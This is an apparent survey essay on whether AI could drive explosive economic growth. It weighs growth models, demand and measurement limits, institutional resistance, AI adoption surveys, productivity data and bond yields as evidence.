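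After 25 years of growth at 30%, an economy would be about 700 times larger. To improve travel that much, someone would have to invent a new form of transport, such as underground trains that cross America in a minute. The country would then have to build the tunnels and scrap its airports and aircraft. Jones adds that the owners of the old equipment would resist.

Davidson replied that incomes could rise enormously without such inventions. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while world output per person averages about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would require a hundredfold increase in output, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth a year. He thought this would not require much new infrastructure.

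That last claim is hard to believe, because rich people spend much of their money on large houses, travel and other people's work. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He thinks the world could produce that much within a decade or so of full automation, but only because robots would build so much.

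Jones objected that most of the increase Davidson describes would come from poor countries catching up, yet those countries already fail to use much existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights. He saw no explanation of how AI would solve these problems. Davidson answered that a lack of skills also keeps countries poor, and that AI could supply skills directly. Skilled people who move to poor countries usually earn high salaries there, which suggests that their skills remain valuable even where institutions are weak. This is some evidence for Davidson's view, though it conflicts with Hammond's point that migrants to America earn much more without gaining any new skills.

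Davidson's better example is expert services. An AI that matched the best human experts could give everyone as much medical advice, teaching, legal help and therapy as they wanted, mostly through devices they already own. It could also guide a plumber or factory worker through a difficult job. These services would require more computing power but no tunnels or new airports.

Jones accepted that such services could be excellent, but expected their prices to collapse and their share of GDP to shrink towards zero. He calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated a fourfold rise for the same case. Both used the same kind of formula, but Davidson set σ at two thirds, while Jones's result implies about 0.37, which is closer to most of the estimates in the last section. An economy growing 30% a year would achieve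 Jones's gain in about a year and a half and Davidson's in a little over five years.

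## Whether demand, measurement and institutions cap growth

Even if AI and robots could make as much of everything as people ordered, measured growth could stay far below 30% a year. People might run out of things they want to buy, statisticians might give hardly any weight to things that have become cheap, or laws and interest groups might keep the machines out of much of the economy.

### Finite time and senses

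Most economic studies of AI examine how much more firms could produce with it. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) points out that few examine what people would want the extra output for.

In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond argues that people remain the economy's final customers however much work AI does, and that they have limited time and senses. The comedian Jay Leno owns far more cars than he can regularly drive, so Hammond thinks the collection is closer to savings than to consumption. Some achievements also happen only once, such as raising a country's literacy to 100%.

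The limited time people have to consume would not cap growth soon. World output per person is about $1.70 for each waking hour. Davidson's example of people who consume $1 million a year equals about $170 an hour, and after 25 years of 30% growth the world average would be about $1,200 an hour. People pay that much for an hour of surgery or a private flight, but few could spend at that rate all day on the goods now for sale. The United States starts about eight times as rich as the world average, so at the same growth rate it would reach each of these levels about eight years sooner.

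The value people get from an hour can also rise. A great film and a dull one send about the same amount of light to the eye, so a limit on what the senses can take in is weak evidence of a limit on what people will pay. Davidson gives a more extreme example in his replies to Benjamin Jones's *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, asking what people would pay to live for more than a thousand years. Hammond replies in his essay that even radical life extension has limits, because memories fade.

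The main reply to Hammond is that new goods keep appearing. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a medieval society whose only consumption good is the horse. Its economists would find that each extra horse adds less to people's welfare, and might wrongly conclude that welfare has a ceiling.

There is some evidence that firms invent things for richer customers to buy. *Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (2017) finds that annual inflation was 0.65 percentage points lower for American households earning over $100,000 than for those earning under $30,000. As demand from richer households grew, firms introduced more products for them, and the competition pushed down the prices of existing ones. Michelacci, Paciello and Pozzi, in *The Extensive Margin of Aggregate Consumption Demand*, attribute about half of the changes in American spending on non-durable goods to products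 that households had not been buying before. This is weaker evidence, because those products may already have been on sale.

Markets may not always supply enough new goods. *Secular Satiation* (2017) describes a model in which people can get enough of any one product but never tire of variety. A planner would always introduce enough new products to keep people wanting more, but a market economy can settle in a state where people have all they want of everything on sale. People's expectations can affect which outcome the market reaches.

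Hammond's point about literacy applies to nearly everything that has raised living standards. Households got running water and electric light only once, but growth continued at about 2% a year because other improvements followed. Growth would end only if possible improvements ran out, which is a limit on ideas more than on demand.

GDP also includes investment. An economy growing 30% a year would spend at least a third of its output on new machines and buildings, so much of the demand would come from firms. Hammond objects that if owners put all their income into more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving something like China's ghost cities. He is right if owners invest only to sell to consumers, but some may want the projects themselves. Hammond compares space colonies to Jay Leno's car collection and says that a billionaire who sends robots to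 terraform Mars does nothing for his own welfare, but GDP would still include the rockets.

Davidson suggests separating human GDP from an AI GDP that includes what AIs and robots consume, and thinks AI GDP could grow by 30% a year for longer than human GDP could. Under current GDP rules, a robot's electricity is a cost of production, like fuel for a truck. It would count as final consumption only if statisticians started to treat AIs as customers.

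Limited demand is therefore unlikely to lower the peak of a surge that starts from today's incomes, but it could lower the steady growth rate that follows if new products stop appearing or people stop caring about them.

### When prices collapse

Hammond also imagines a planet made of diamond. If people could reach it, diamonds would become as cheap as sand, and the planet would add very little to GDP. Something similar happens whenever a product becomes abundant, because of how statisticians calculate real GDP. They average the growth of all products, weighting each by its share of spending:

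real growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here g is the growth in the quantity of a product, adjusted for quality, and s is its share of spending. If one sector with 5% of spending triples its output every year while everything else grows by 2%, the economy's growth using the first year's shares is 0.05 × 200% + 0.95 × 2%, or 11.9%.

By the end of the year, though, the fast sector's price has fallen and its share has probably changed. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, explains in its glossary entry *Chain-type indexes* that the official figures use weights from both years and then link each year's growth to the next in a chain. The IMF's manual on national accounts recommends this kind of average but also allows countries to use the earlier year's weights alone. Two countries with identical economies could therefore report different growth.

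The table uses the American method. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how far the price must fall for people to buy three times as much.

| What happens to spending on the fast sector | Its share after five years | GDP growth in year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (σ = 0.5) | 0.02% | 7.5% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Stays at 5% (σ = 1) | 5% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Rises (σ = 2) | 44% | 9.9% | 23% | 53% |

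In all three cases the sector produces 243 times as much after five years. In the first case, GDP growth is almost back to 2% by then, and total output has risen by only 20%. Measured at the first year's prices, total output would have risen 13-fold.

Measuring growth at old prices can be just as misleading. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. At the old price of juice, output would have grown enormously, but nobody would think the economy had grown that much.

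So far, AI looks most like the third row. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94% a year. Even so, spending on AI computing in the United States rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. Adjusted for quality, AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year.

They also calculate an "AI GDP", which treats all data centres and AI laboratories as a separate economy that trades with the rest. It was about $250 billion in 2025, or $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, roughly the output of the entire American economy.

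Very little of this reaches official GDP growth. When a law firm buys AI services, statisticians treat them as an input to legal advice, so they add to GDP only if clients get more or better advice. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the statistics missed at most 2 percentage points of American growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025, which assumes that all the quality improvements passed directly into final products. They don't think the true error is large enough to matter much yet. One reason, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), is that extra speed and power may be worth little to users beyond some point.

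Korinek and McKelvey expect this to change if AI can replace workers. Buyers would then compare AI's price with a worker's wage instead of the price of last year's model, the price might stop falling, and growth could jump in the official figures. But competition between AI suppliers would push the price towards the cost of computing, whatever the worker used to earn, so the jump seems likely only if computing power is scarce.

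### Growth without welfare, and welfare without growth

Trammell shows that measured growth can slow because life has improved. In his example, an economy produces only food, and output rises by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music, so measured growth falls towards 1%. Banning quartets at the start would have kept growth at 5%, but everyone would have been worse off because they would have had the same amount of food and no music.

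This resembles the cost disease, but here the product whose output grows slowly is a new one, so the process can repeat forever. Trammell compares it with books. Anyone can now open unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. If every product eventually became free in this way, measured growth could stay constant throughout. He tentatively suggests that this helps explain why growth in rich countries has been so steady. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, also explains stable GDP growth through new goods, with a constant number arriving each year. But the output of new goods doesn't always grow slowly. Trammell notes that semiconductor output has grown much faster than the output of musical performances.

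Free services are a more familiar gap in the statistics. GDP doesn't include the benefit people get from a free AI assistant. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) presents a project that tries to measure such benefits by asking people how much money they would need to give up a free product. If 250 million American adults each wanted $1,000 a year to give up free AI tools, the tools would be worth $250 billion, or less than 1% of GDP. For GDP to miss a single year of 30% growth, the value of free services would have to rise by $36,000 per adult in that year. Free medical advice that cured serious diseases might be worth that much, but a better chatbot probably wouldn't be.

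Over long periods, the choice of measure makes a very large difference to estimated growth. *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy* estimates that American welfare grew by at least 1.5% a year between 1800 and 2000, and perhaps by as much as 10%. Over two centuries, the lower rate would make people about 20 times better off, and the higher rate almost 200 million times.

Hammond expects rich societies to spend more on positional goods, which people value because others have less or worse. He thinks competition for these goods could keep measured GDP rising without making people happier. Whether GDP rises depends on what people compete for. Output rises if they order ever larger yachts, but bidding for a fixed number of beach houses only pushes up rents, and real GDP excludes price rises. The houses also take a growing share of spending. If 90% of spending went to things in fixed supply,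 30% growth in everything else would produce overall growth of only 3%.

Virtual goods could make GDP fall. Hammond writes that in a convincing virtual world he could own a thousand cars for the cost of the electricity. People would feel rich while car factories closed. Conversely, an economy that used all its extra output to build more factories could report growth far above 30% while its people lived no better.

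Trammell still thinks very fast measured growth is the natural expectation if machines can do everything, including building more machines. He notes that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and robots might multiply faster. But he sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen tenfold. Overall, he thinks growth is about as likely as not to peak at more than ten times today's rate.

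These effects could lower both the peak and the final growth rate in official statistics without slowing production. So someone could forecast that measured growth will stay below 30% and still expect very large changes in how people live.

### Slow adopters

Unlike measurement problems, institutions can slow production itself. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Tyler Cowen (2025) says he is as optimistic about AI models as the average expert he hears. But he expects change to be slow because much of the economy consists of government or sectors that depend on its money, and he thinks these will adopt AI slowly and use it badly. He has used university faculty senate meetings to illustrate the point.

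Cowen also expects people to become the weakest part of any team that includes AI. If AI finds ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs will depend on how fast the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. Better ideas would still increase the number of new drugs, but by less than ten times. If one trial in ten now succeeds, and AI picks candidates well enough to raise that to three in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many drugs.

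He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests that extra intelligence doesn't raise productivity dramatically. This is weak evidence about AI, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model but can't copy its cleverest employee. His point about teams is stronger, but it applies only where people stay involved in the work.

Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. In a May 2026 talk he put growth at about 2.5% instead of 2%, according to the video description in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley* (2026). He says this compounds to make the world very different within a few decades, but after 30 years people would be only 16% richer than without the extra growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, also expect long lags but predict a much bigger effect.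 They consider 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years, and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

### Owners, workers and permits

Some people will have good reasons to resist the spread of AI. Benjamin Jones argues in his comments on Davidson's report that airlines would fight a technology that made their aircraft worthless, as would pilots if it made their skills worthless. He expects the same from doctors and lawyers, and doubts that governments would lay off most of their own staff, who often have powerful unions. Governments already struggle to protect displaced workers at ordinary rates of growth.

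If the economy grew 30% a year, today's output would be only about a quarter of total output after five years. Existing owners and workers would therefore have the most power to block change at the start, before the new industries had grown.

They could use many existing rules. In Clancy and Besiroglu's debate, Clancy points out that American carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission and environmental reviews, and autonomous aircraft need clearance from the aviation regulator. Lawyers, accountants, plumbers and beauticians need licences. He doesn't think any one of these rules would prevent explosive growth, but he expects their effects to add up. Governments would eventually change many of them, but through slow democratic procedures.

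Such delays, like any slowdown in adoption, would make a surge lower and longer without changing the total gain.

### Competition between states

Davidson thinks political resistance could delay explosive growth but not prevent it permanently. If one region let AI and robots run its economy, its output would grow explosively, and other regions would either copy it or become a small part of the world economy.

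One fast-growing country could take a while to raise world growth much. A country with 1% of world output that grew by 30% a year, while the others grew by 3%, would need about 20 years to produce half of the world's output. After ten years, world growth would still be only about 5.5%. A country that started with 10% of world output would reach half in a little over nine years. Rivals might copy it much sooner, for fear of losing military power or investment, but they might also refuse to sell it chips and raw materials.

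Trammell agrees that some jurisdiction will eventually let the machines work freely, but he finds it plausible that slow adoption and internationally coordinated rules will hold growth back a lot for two or three decades.

Similar pressure exists within countries, where a company that uses AI can undercut one that doesn't. Davidson suggests that a qualified professional might sign off work done by AI. Besiroglu adds that the gains would give people strong reasons to remove or evade restrictions. He estimated in 2023 that the cost of training a given AI model falls by about 60% a year, or roughly 10,000-fold in a decade, so enforcing a ban could require unprecedented surveillance. That argument applies better to software than to factories, which are hard to hide and need land and power lines. Besiroglu accepts that regulation has slowed other technologies, including nuclear energy.

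Erdil and Besiroglu expect growth to break through such barriers. Hammond objects that this amounts to predicting "massive property rights violations" and a change of regime. He thinks today's institutions could not survive even a fraction of the pace they describe. China's rapid growth doesn't reassure him because China started from a much lower base, and he compares the difference to a person surviving a car's acceleration from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600.

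Besiroglu had already conceded part of this in the debate with Clancy. If human labour lost most of its value, he said, the people who profit from AI might use it to suppress protests, and could build data centres far from cities, where sabotage is harder. They would then have a lot of influence over the rules. So the claim that competition will overcome resistance is partly a prediction about politics, and growth models are little help in judging it.

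Voters may choose to keep some rules, such as those requiring judges and elected leaders to be human, even if machines could do the work better. If those services remained essential and hard to expand, they would take a growing share of spending and lower both the peak growth rate and the steady rate that follows.

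## How fast AI is spreading and whether productivity has responded

About a quarter of American firms use AI, and the share is still rising. The figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any part of the business in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the results, puts the share at 17.3% for the survey period ending in mid-November 2025 and 25.0% for the one ending on 1 November 2026.

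The series has two breaks. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. On that narrower question, the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, the Bureau began calling AI "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The share slipped from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey with the new name and recovered in the next, so the name seems to have made little difference.

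Other counts are much higher. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census answers by employment. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports payments data from Ramp, a financial technology company. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. For American workers, the main source is a quarterly survey that economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use. Its results appear in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) and, for spring 2026, on a page by Poleg.

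| Who is counted | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | Used AI in the past two weeks | 25% (November 2026) |
| US firms, weighted by employment | The same | 32% (winter 2025–26) |
| US firms in Ramp's data | Paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| Firms in four countries | Executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% (early 2026) |
| US workers | Use generative AI for their job | 41% (November 2025) |
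| US workers | Used it for work in the past week | nearly 40% (spring 2026) |

The basic Census figure gives a two-person plumbing firm the same weight as a bank with 50,000 staff, and small firms use AI less. In Willison's averages for the six surveys up to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. Ramp's data cover only the firms in its sample, but the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the result as more than half of all businesses. Workers may also use a chatbot without telling their employer, and an executive may count a single small trial as AI use.

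### Where AI is on the S-curve

Adoption by firms shows no sign of slowing. The Census figure rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks after mid-November 2025 and by 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks.

AI use appeared to flatten once before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing that AI use among the largest firms had slipped from about 14% to 12%. Two months later the Bureau broadened its question, and under the new wording the share of the largest firms using AI rose from around 30% in February 2026 to over 40% in October.

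How far along the curve AI has come depends on how many firms will eventually use it. A logistic curve drawn through the first and last surveys before the October name change gives:

| Share of firms that eventually use AI | Halfway point | Time from 10% to 90% of eventual users | Forecast for October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | end of 2028 | 8.7 years | 35% |
| 50% | October 2026 | 6.4 years | 33% |

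In one case, AI adoption is only a quarter of the way to its eventual level, and in the other, it has just passed its point of fastest growth. A year from now, the two forecasts would still differ by only two percentage points, and a single survey can easily be off by one point.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) measured how fast technologies spread after their first mass-market product. Use of generative AI at work had spread about as fast as the personal computer, and total use, including at home, had spread faster than either the computer or the internet. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, 41% of workers were using generative AI, compared with 40–50% after ten years for each earlier technology in the histories behind Arnon's projection.

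The comparison with personal computers makes AI's spread look somewhat more impressive than it is. An early personal computer cost thousands of dollars, and somebody had to install it. Anyone who already has a computer and an internet connection can start using a chatbot in a minute, for free, without changing anything else about how they work.

### Using AI and reorganising around it

Some workers in most occupations use AI, but it has become the normal method for hardly any tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in over 80% of occupations, and at least half do in only 40%. Among the tasks that jobs involve, the share of workers using AI reaches a fifth for over 40% of tasks and half for fewer than 3%.

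Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If everyone used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, and was 30% more productive during that time, output per hour would rise by about 1%. Nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years.

No regular survey directly measures whether firms have reorganised their work around AI. Employment is a rough indicator, because a firm that had done so would probably need more people in some roles and fewer in others, though these changes could cancel out. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% of firms in the Census survey for winter 2025–26 said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months. The share was 94.6% two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

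Using the Census figure to time any surge may place it too early. A count of factories that owned an electric motor would have put the peak too early, because factories gained most from motors after they had changed their layout. AI models that can carry out a whole day's programming became available only recently, and many firms that count as users are probably still using AI mainly to draft emails and summarise documents.

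### What the productivity figures show

American labour productivity (output per hour of work) has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports annualised growth of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since 2020. Quarterly growth varies a lot, and it was only 1.4% in the previous quarter. Growth over the full year was 2.4%.

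Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But the average since 1947 is 2.2%, so the recent pace is a return to normal after a slow decade. Growth has also been uneven, with manufacturing productivity rising by only 0.3% a year since 2019 and falling slightly over the past year.

The improvement in productivity began before AI could have caused much of it. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, the economist Chad Syverson dates it to mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, when investment in AI was still small. He points out that Americans were starting more businesses and changing jobs more often after the pandemic, which fits the timing better than AI does. AI could nevertheless be contributing now.

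*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026), written for the San Francisco Fed, separates growth into its sources. TFP in this table is the growth that remains after accounting for investment, workers' skills, and how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

| Period | Output per hour, growth a year | TFP, growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
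| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Growth in output per hour has risen by one percentage point, but growth in total factor productivity has risen by only 0.2 points. More investment and more intensive use of workers and machines together added 1.3 points a year to growth in output per hour after the start of 2023, nearly double what they added before.

Productivity growth looks even weaker in the latest year. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* data show TFP rising by 1.1% in the four quarters to mid-2026, but it would have fallen by 0.4% if firms had not used their workers and machines more intensively. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' official figures, which don't adjust for how intensively firms use workers and machines, also show TFP growth slowing, from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025.

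Suppose AI will eventually raise TFP by 10%, every firm will eventually use it, and each firm gets the full gain when it starts. AI would then already be adding 0.9 points a year to TFP growth, given the adoption curve above. No such increase appears in the data. Either the gain from today's uses is well below 10% or it comes some time after a firm first reports using AI. Flat TFP also fits the early part of a J-curve, when firms are building up skills and procedures that statisticians don't count.

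The 1990s give optimists some encouragement. Fortune (2026) notes that labour productivity growth picked up from about 1996, before TFP growth did, and that the full benefits of the internet appeared in the data several years later.

### Data centres and revisions

Investment in data centres can raise measured growth before AI makes anyone more productive. Construction adds to GDP while it is under way, and afterwards the economy has more capital per worker. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. America imports many of the chips and servers, so the share from domestic production must have been smaller.

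Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson described the same order of events in November 2026. He said the AI boom was raising demand and inflation, and that productivity gains could ease price pressures later, but he gave no date (reported in Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

Total output has not grown unusually fast either. Real GDP rose by 2.1% in the year to mid-2026, almost exactly the San Francisco Fed's estimate of the long-run trend. Productivity grew faster than before, but employment grew slowly.

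Revisions to productivity data are large compared with the effects economists are looking for. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a first estimate of 3.6%, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics later revised to 4.9%, mainly because it had underestimated output. In March 2026 the Bureau also lowered its count of hours worked in six earlier quarters, which raised productivity in each of them. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That 0.2-point increase is as large as the largest effect Arnon expects AI to have in any year.

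### Whether heavy users of AI have gained more

If AI is already raising productivity, industries that use it more should have sped up more. Syverson tested this in his August essay:

1. For each sector, he multiplied average productivity growth by the sector's share of all hours worked. This gives the sector's contribution to growth in the whole economy.
2. He subtracted the contribution in 2007–19 from the contribution in 2019–25.
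3. He compared this change with the share of firms in the sector using AI in 2025, weighted by employment.

Productivity growth tended to increase more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, because its productivity growth rose sharply although few retailers used AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance, but Syverson warns that it is risky to leave out an observation because it doesn't fit.

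The dates are a bigger problem than retail, because the later period begins in 2019 and so includes the pandemic and more than three years before ChatGPT. The sectors where AI use is highest, such as information and finance, were also the easiest to move to remote work and online sales, so a positive result could reflect those changes rather than AI.

Li made a similar comparison using 2024–25 as the later period, when many more firms were using AI. Professional services contributed more to productivity growth than before the pandemic, and their contribution rose more than other industries' did. But three other industries that use AI heavily (information, finance and education) contributed no more than before. This comparison is better timed than the earlier one, yet it gives weaker evidence that AI use is linked to productivity growth. However, noise can easily distort two years of data,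 and education is hard to measure because its output often has no market price.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, use a different method and reach a more positive conclusion. They attribute half of American labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software and the research behind it. This estimate includes both the productivity gains of software makers, weighted by the size of their industry, and the gains from other firms equipping their workers with more software.

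One argument is that AI can have a larger early effect than steam did because the industry it improves is already large. Software production is about 4% of GDP in some economies. Steam engine production reached that share only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared.

Their estimate covers all software, including payroll systems and video games, and most of the period came before ChatGPT. They choose 2017 because Google researchers published the neural network design behind today's language models that year, but few businesses used such models for several years afterwards.

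Their own figures also support a less dramatic reading. Productivity growth rose from 0.8% a year in 2012–17 to 2.0% in 2017–24. Software accounted for half of growth in the later period and half of the increase, so it must have accounted for about half in the earlier period too. Its contribution rose from about 0.4 percentage points to 1.0, but the contribution of everything else rose by about the same amount. An effect specific to AI should have raised software's share.

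Studies of particular workplaces find clearer gains, as in the customer service and writing experiments that Acemoglu used. The gains are smaller in studies of ordinary work across many employers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, whose Danish research Syverson cites, found that chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, with no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Saved time reliably adds to output only when workers use it to produce more, such as by starting another report, rather than to check the first one more carefully or take a longer break.

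### What firms expect

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues have seen almost no effect from AI so far, but on average they predict that it will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, or almost half a percentage point a year. They expect to produce 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people. That would be a respectable gain, but far from explosive growth.

Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. In the winter of 2025–26, Bonney and colleagues found that 22% of firms expected to be using it within six months, and by the following summer 21–22% were. Firms have a harder time predicting how much more productive AI will make them, because most have not experienced a gain.

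Forecasts for the economy differ more over longer horizons. Cowen's forecast for the coming years is only about two points below Moll and Imas's, but McCluskey's for 2040 is far above both. Karger and colleagues found that the disagreement is mainly about what very capable AI would do, so today's data can do little to settle it.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors have money at stake, and the price of a thirty-year bond depends on what they expect over thirty years. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, argue that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. The standard formula is

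r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation. ρ measures how impatient people are, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Fear of human extinction would also raise rates, because people would have less reason to save. Chow and his co-authors find that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates.

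Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded around 2.5% in 2025. Short-term rates gave little sign of faster growth either. The Federal Reserve's policy rate was 3.75–4.00% in November 2026, and investors expected about 4.25% by mid-2027, according to Li. Even if inflation fell from its July level of 3.7% to the 2% target, a 4.25% policy rate would be only a little over 2% in real terms.

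These rates are good evidence that investors don't regard explosive growth as nearly certain. They are much weaker evidence that investors think it unlikely. Suppose growth is 2% for 20 years and then either stays there or jumps to 30% for ten years. With the same values of ρ and γ, a thirty-year bond would yield:

| Chance of explosive growth | Real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
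| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A 10% chance raises the yield by only about a third of a percentage point. The bond is worth most to investors if growth stays slow, because they will need the money then, so that possibility has the most influence on the price. Other forces move yields much more. The same kind of bond yielded close to 4% around 2000 and less than zero in 2021.

A rise in interest rates would be ambiguous too. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) explains that investment in data centres pushes rates up, though weak investment in housing has so far offset this. The upward pressure would exist even if the data centres turned out to be a waste of money. A yield of about 5% could mean that investors see a 50% chance of explosive growth, as in the table, or that they are certain of steady 4% growth.

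Explosive growth might not raise interest rates as much as the formula implies. If people expect AI to take their jobs while its owners collect the gains, most of them have more reason to save. Investors may also not have thought much about the possibility of such growth. Someone who sees their mistake can bet on higher rates, but may have to wait years for others to agree.

### Why early data fit all three views

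Even detecting a change in the growth rate takes time. If annual productivity growth typically falls about 1.5 percentage points above or below its average, reliably detecting a rise of d points takes about (3/d)² years of data. A rise of 0.2 points, the most Arnon expects in any year, would take 225 years to detect, far longer than he expects it to last. The 0.7-point rise since mid-2022 that Syverson describes would take about 18 years, and a three-point rise would take one year.

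A detectable rise would still not settle the argument, because growth speeds up at first under all three views. It would mainly be evidence against the smallest estimates, such as Acemoglu's.

The fastest forecasts are the easiest to test. The default run of Epoch AI's GATE model projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, and growth in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation passes 6% by 2030. If growth is still 2–3% in 2030, those dates will have been wrong, but a slower acceleration, like the one in Jones and Tonetti's other simulation, would still be possible.

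The return-to-trend view is distinctive in predicting that productivity growth will fall back after adoption slows. On the two adoption curves above, AI would reach 90% of its eventual users between about 2030 and 2033. If firms need another decade to reorganise, productivity growth could stay high into the 2040s without contradicting this view. By then, newer kinds of AI will probably have started their own waves of adoption, and it will be hard to tell a long surge from a permanently higher rate.

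Labour's share of income may give an earlier clue. For growth to keep accelerating with average returns to research, machines would have to do so much of the work that labour's share fell to about a third. If the tasks that still need people hold growth back instead, labour's share should eventually rise, because those tasks would become relatively expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, labour received 52.7% of output in American business outside farming, the lowest share since records began in 1947. A falling share is consistent with accelerating growth, but it had been falling for two decades before ChatGPT, and the rest of income includes profits and rent as well as the return on machines.
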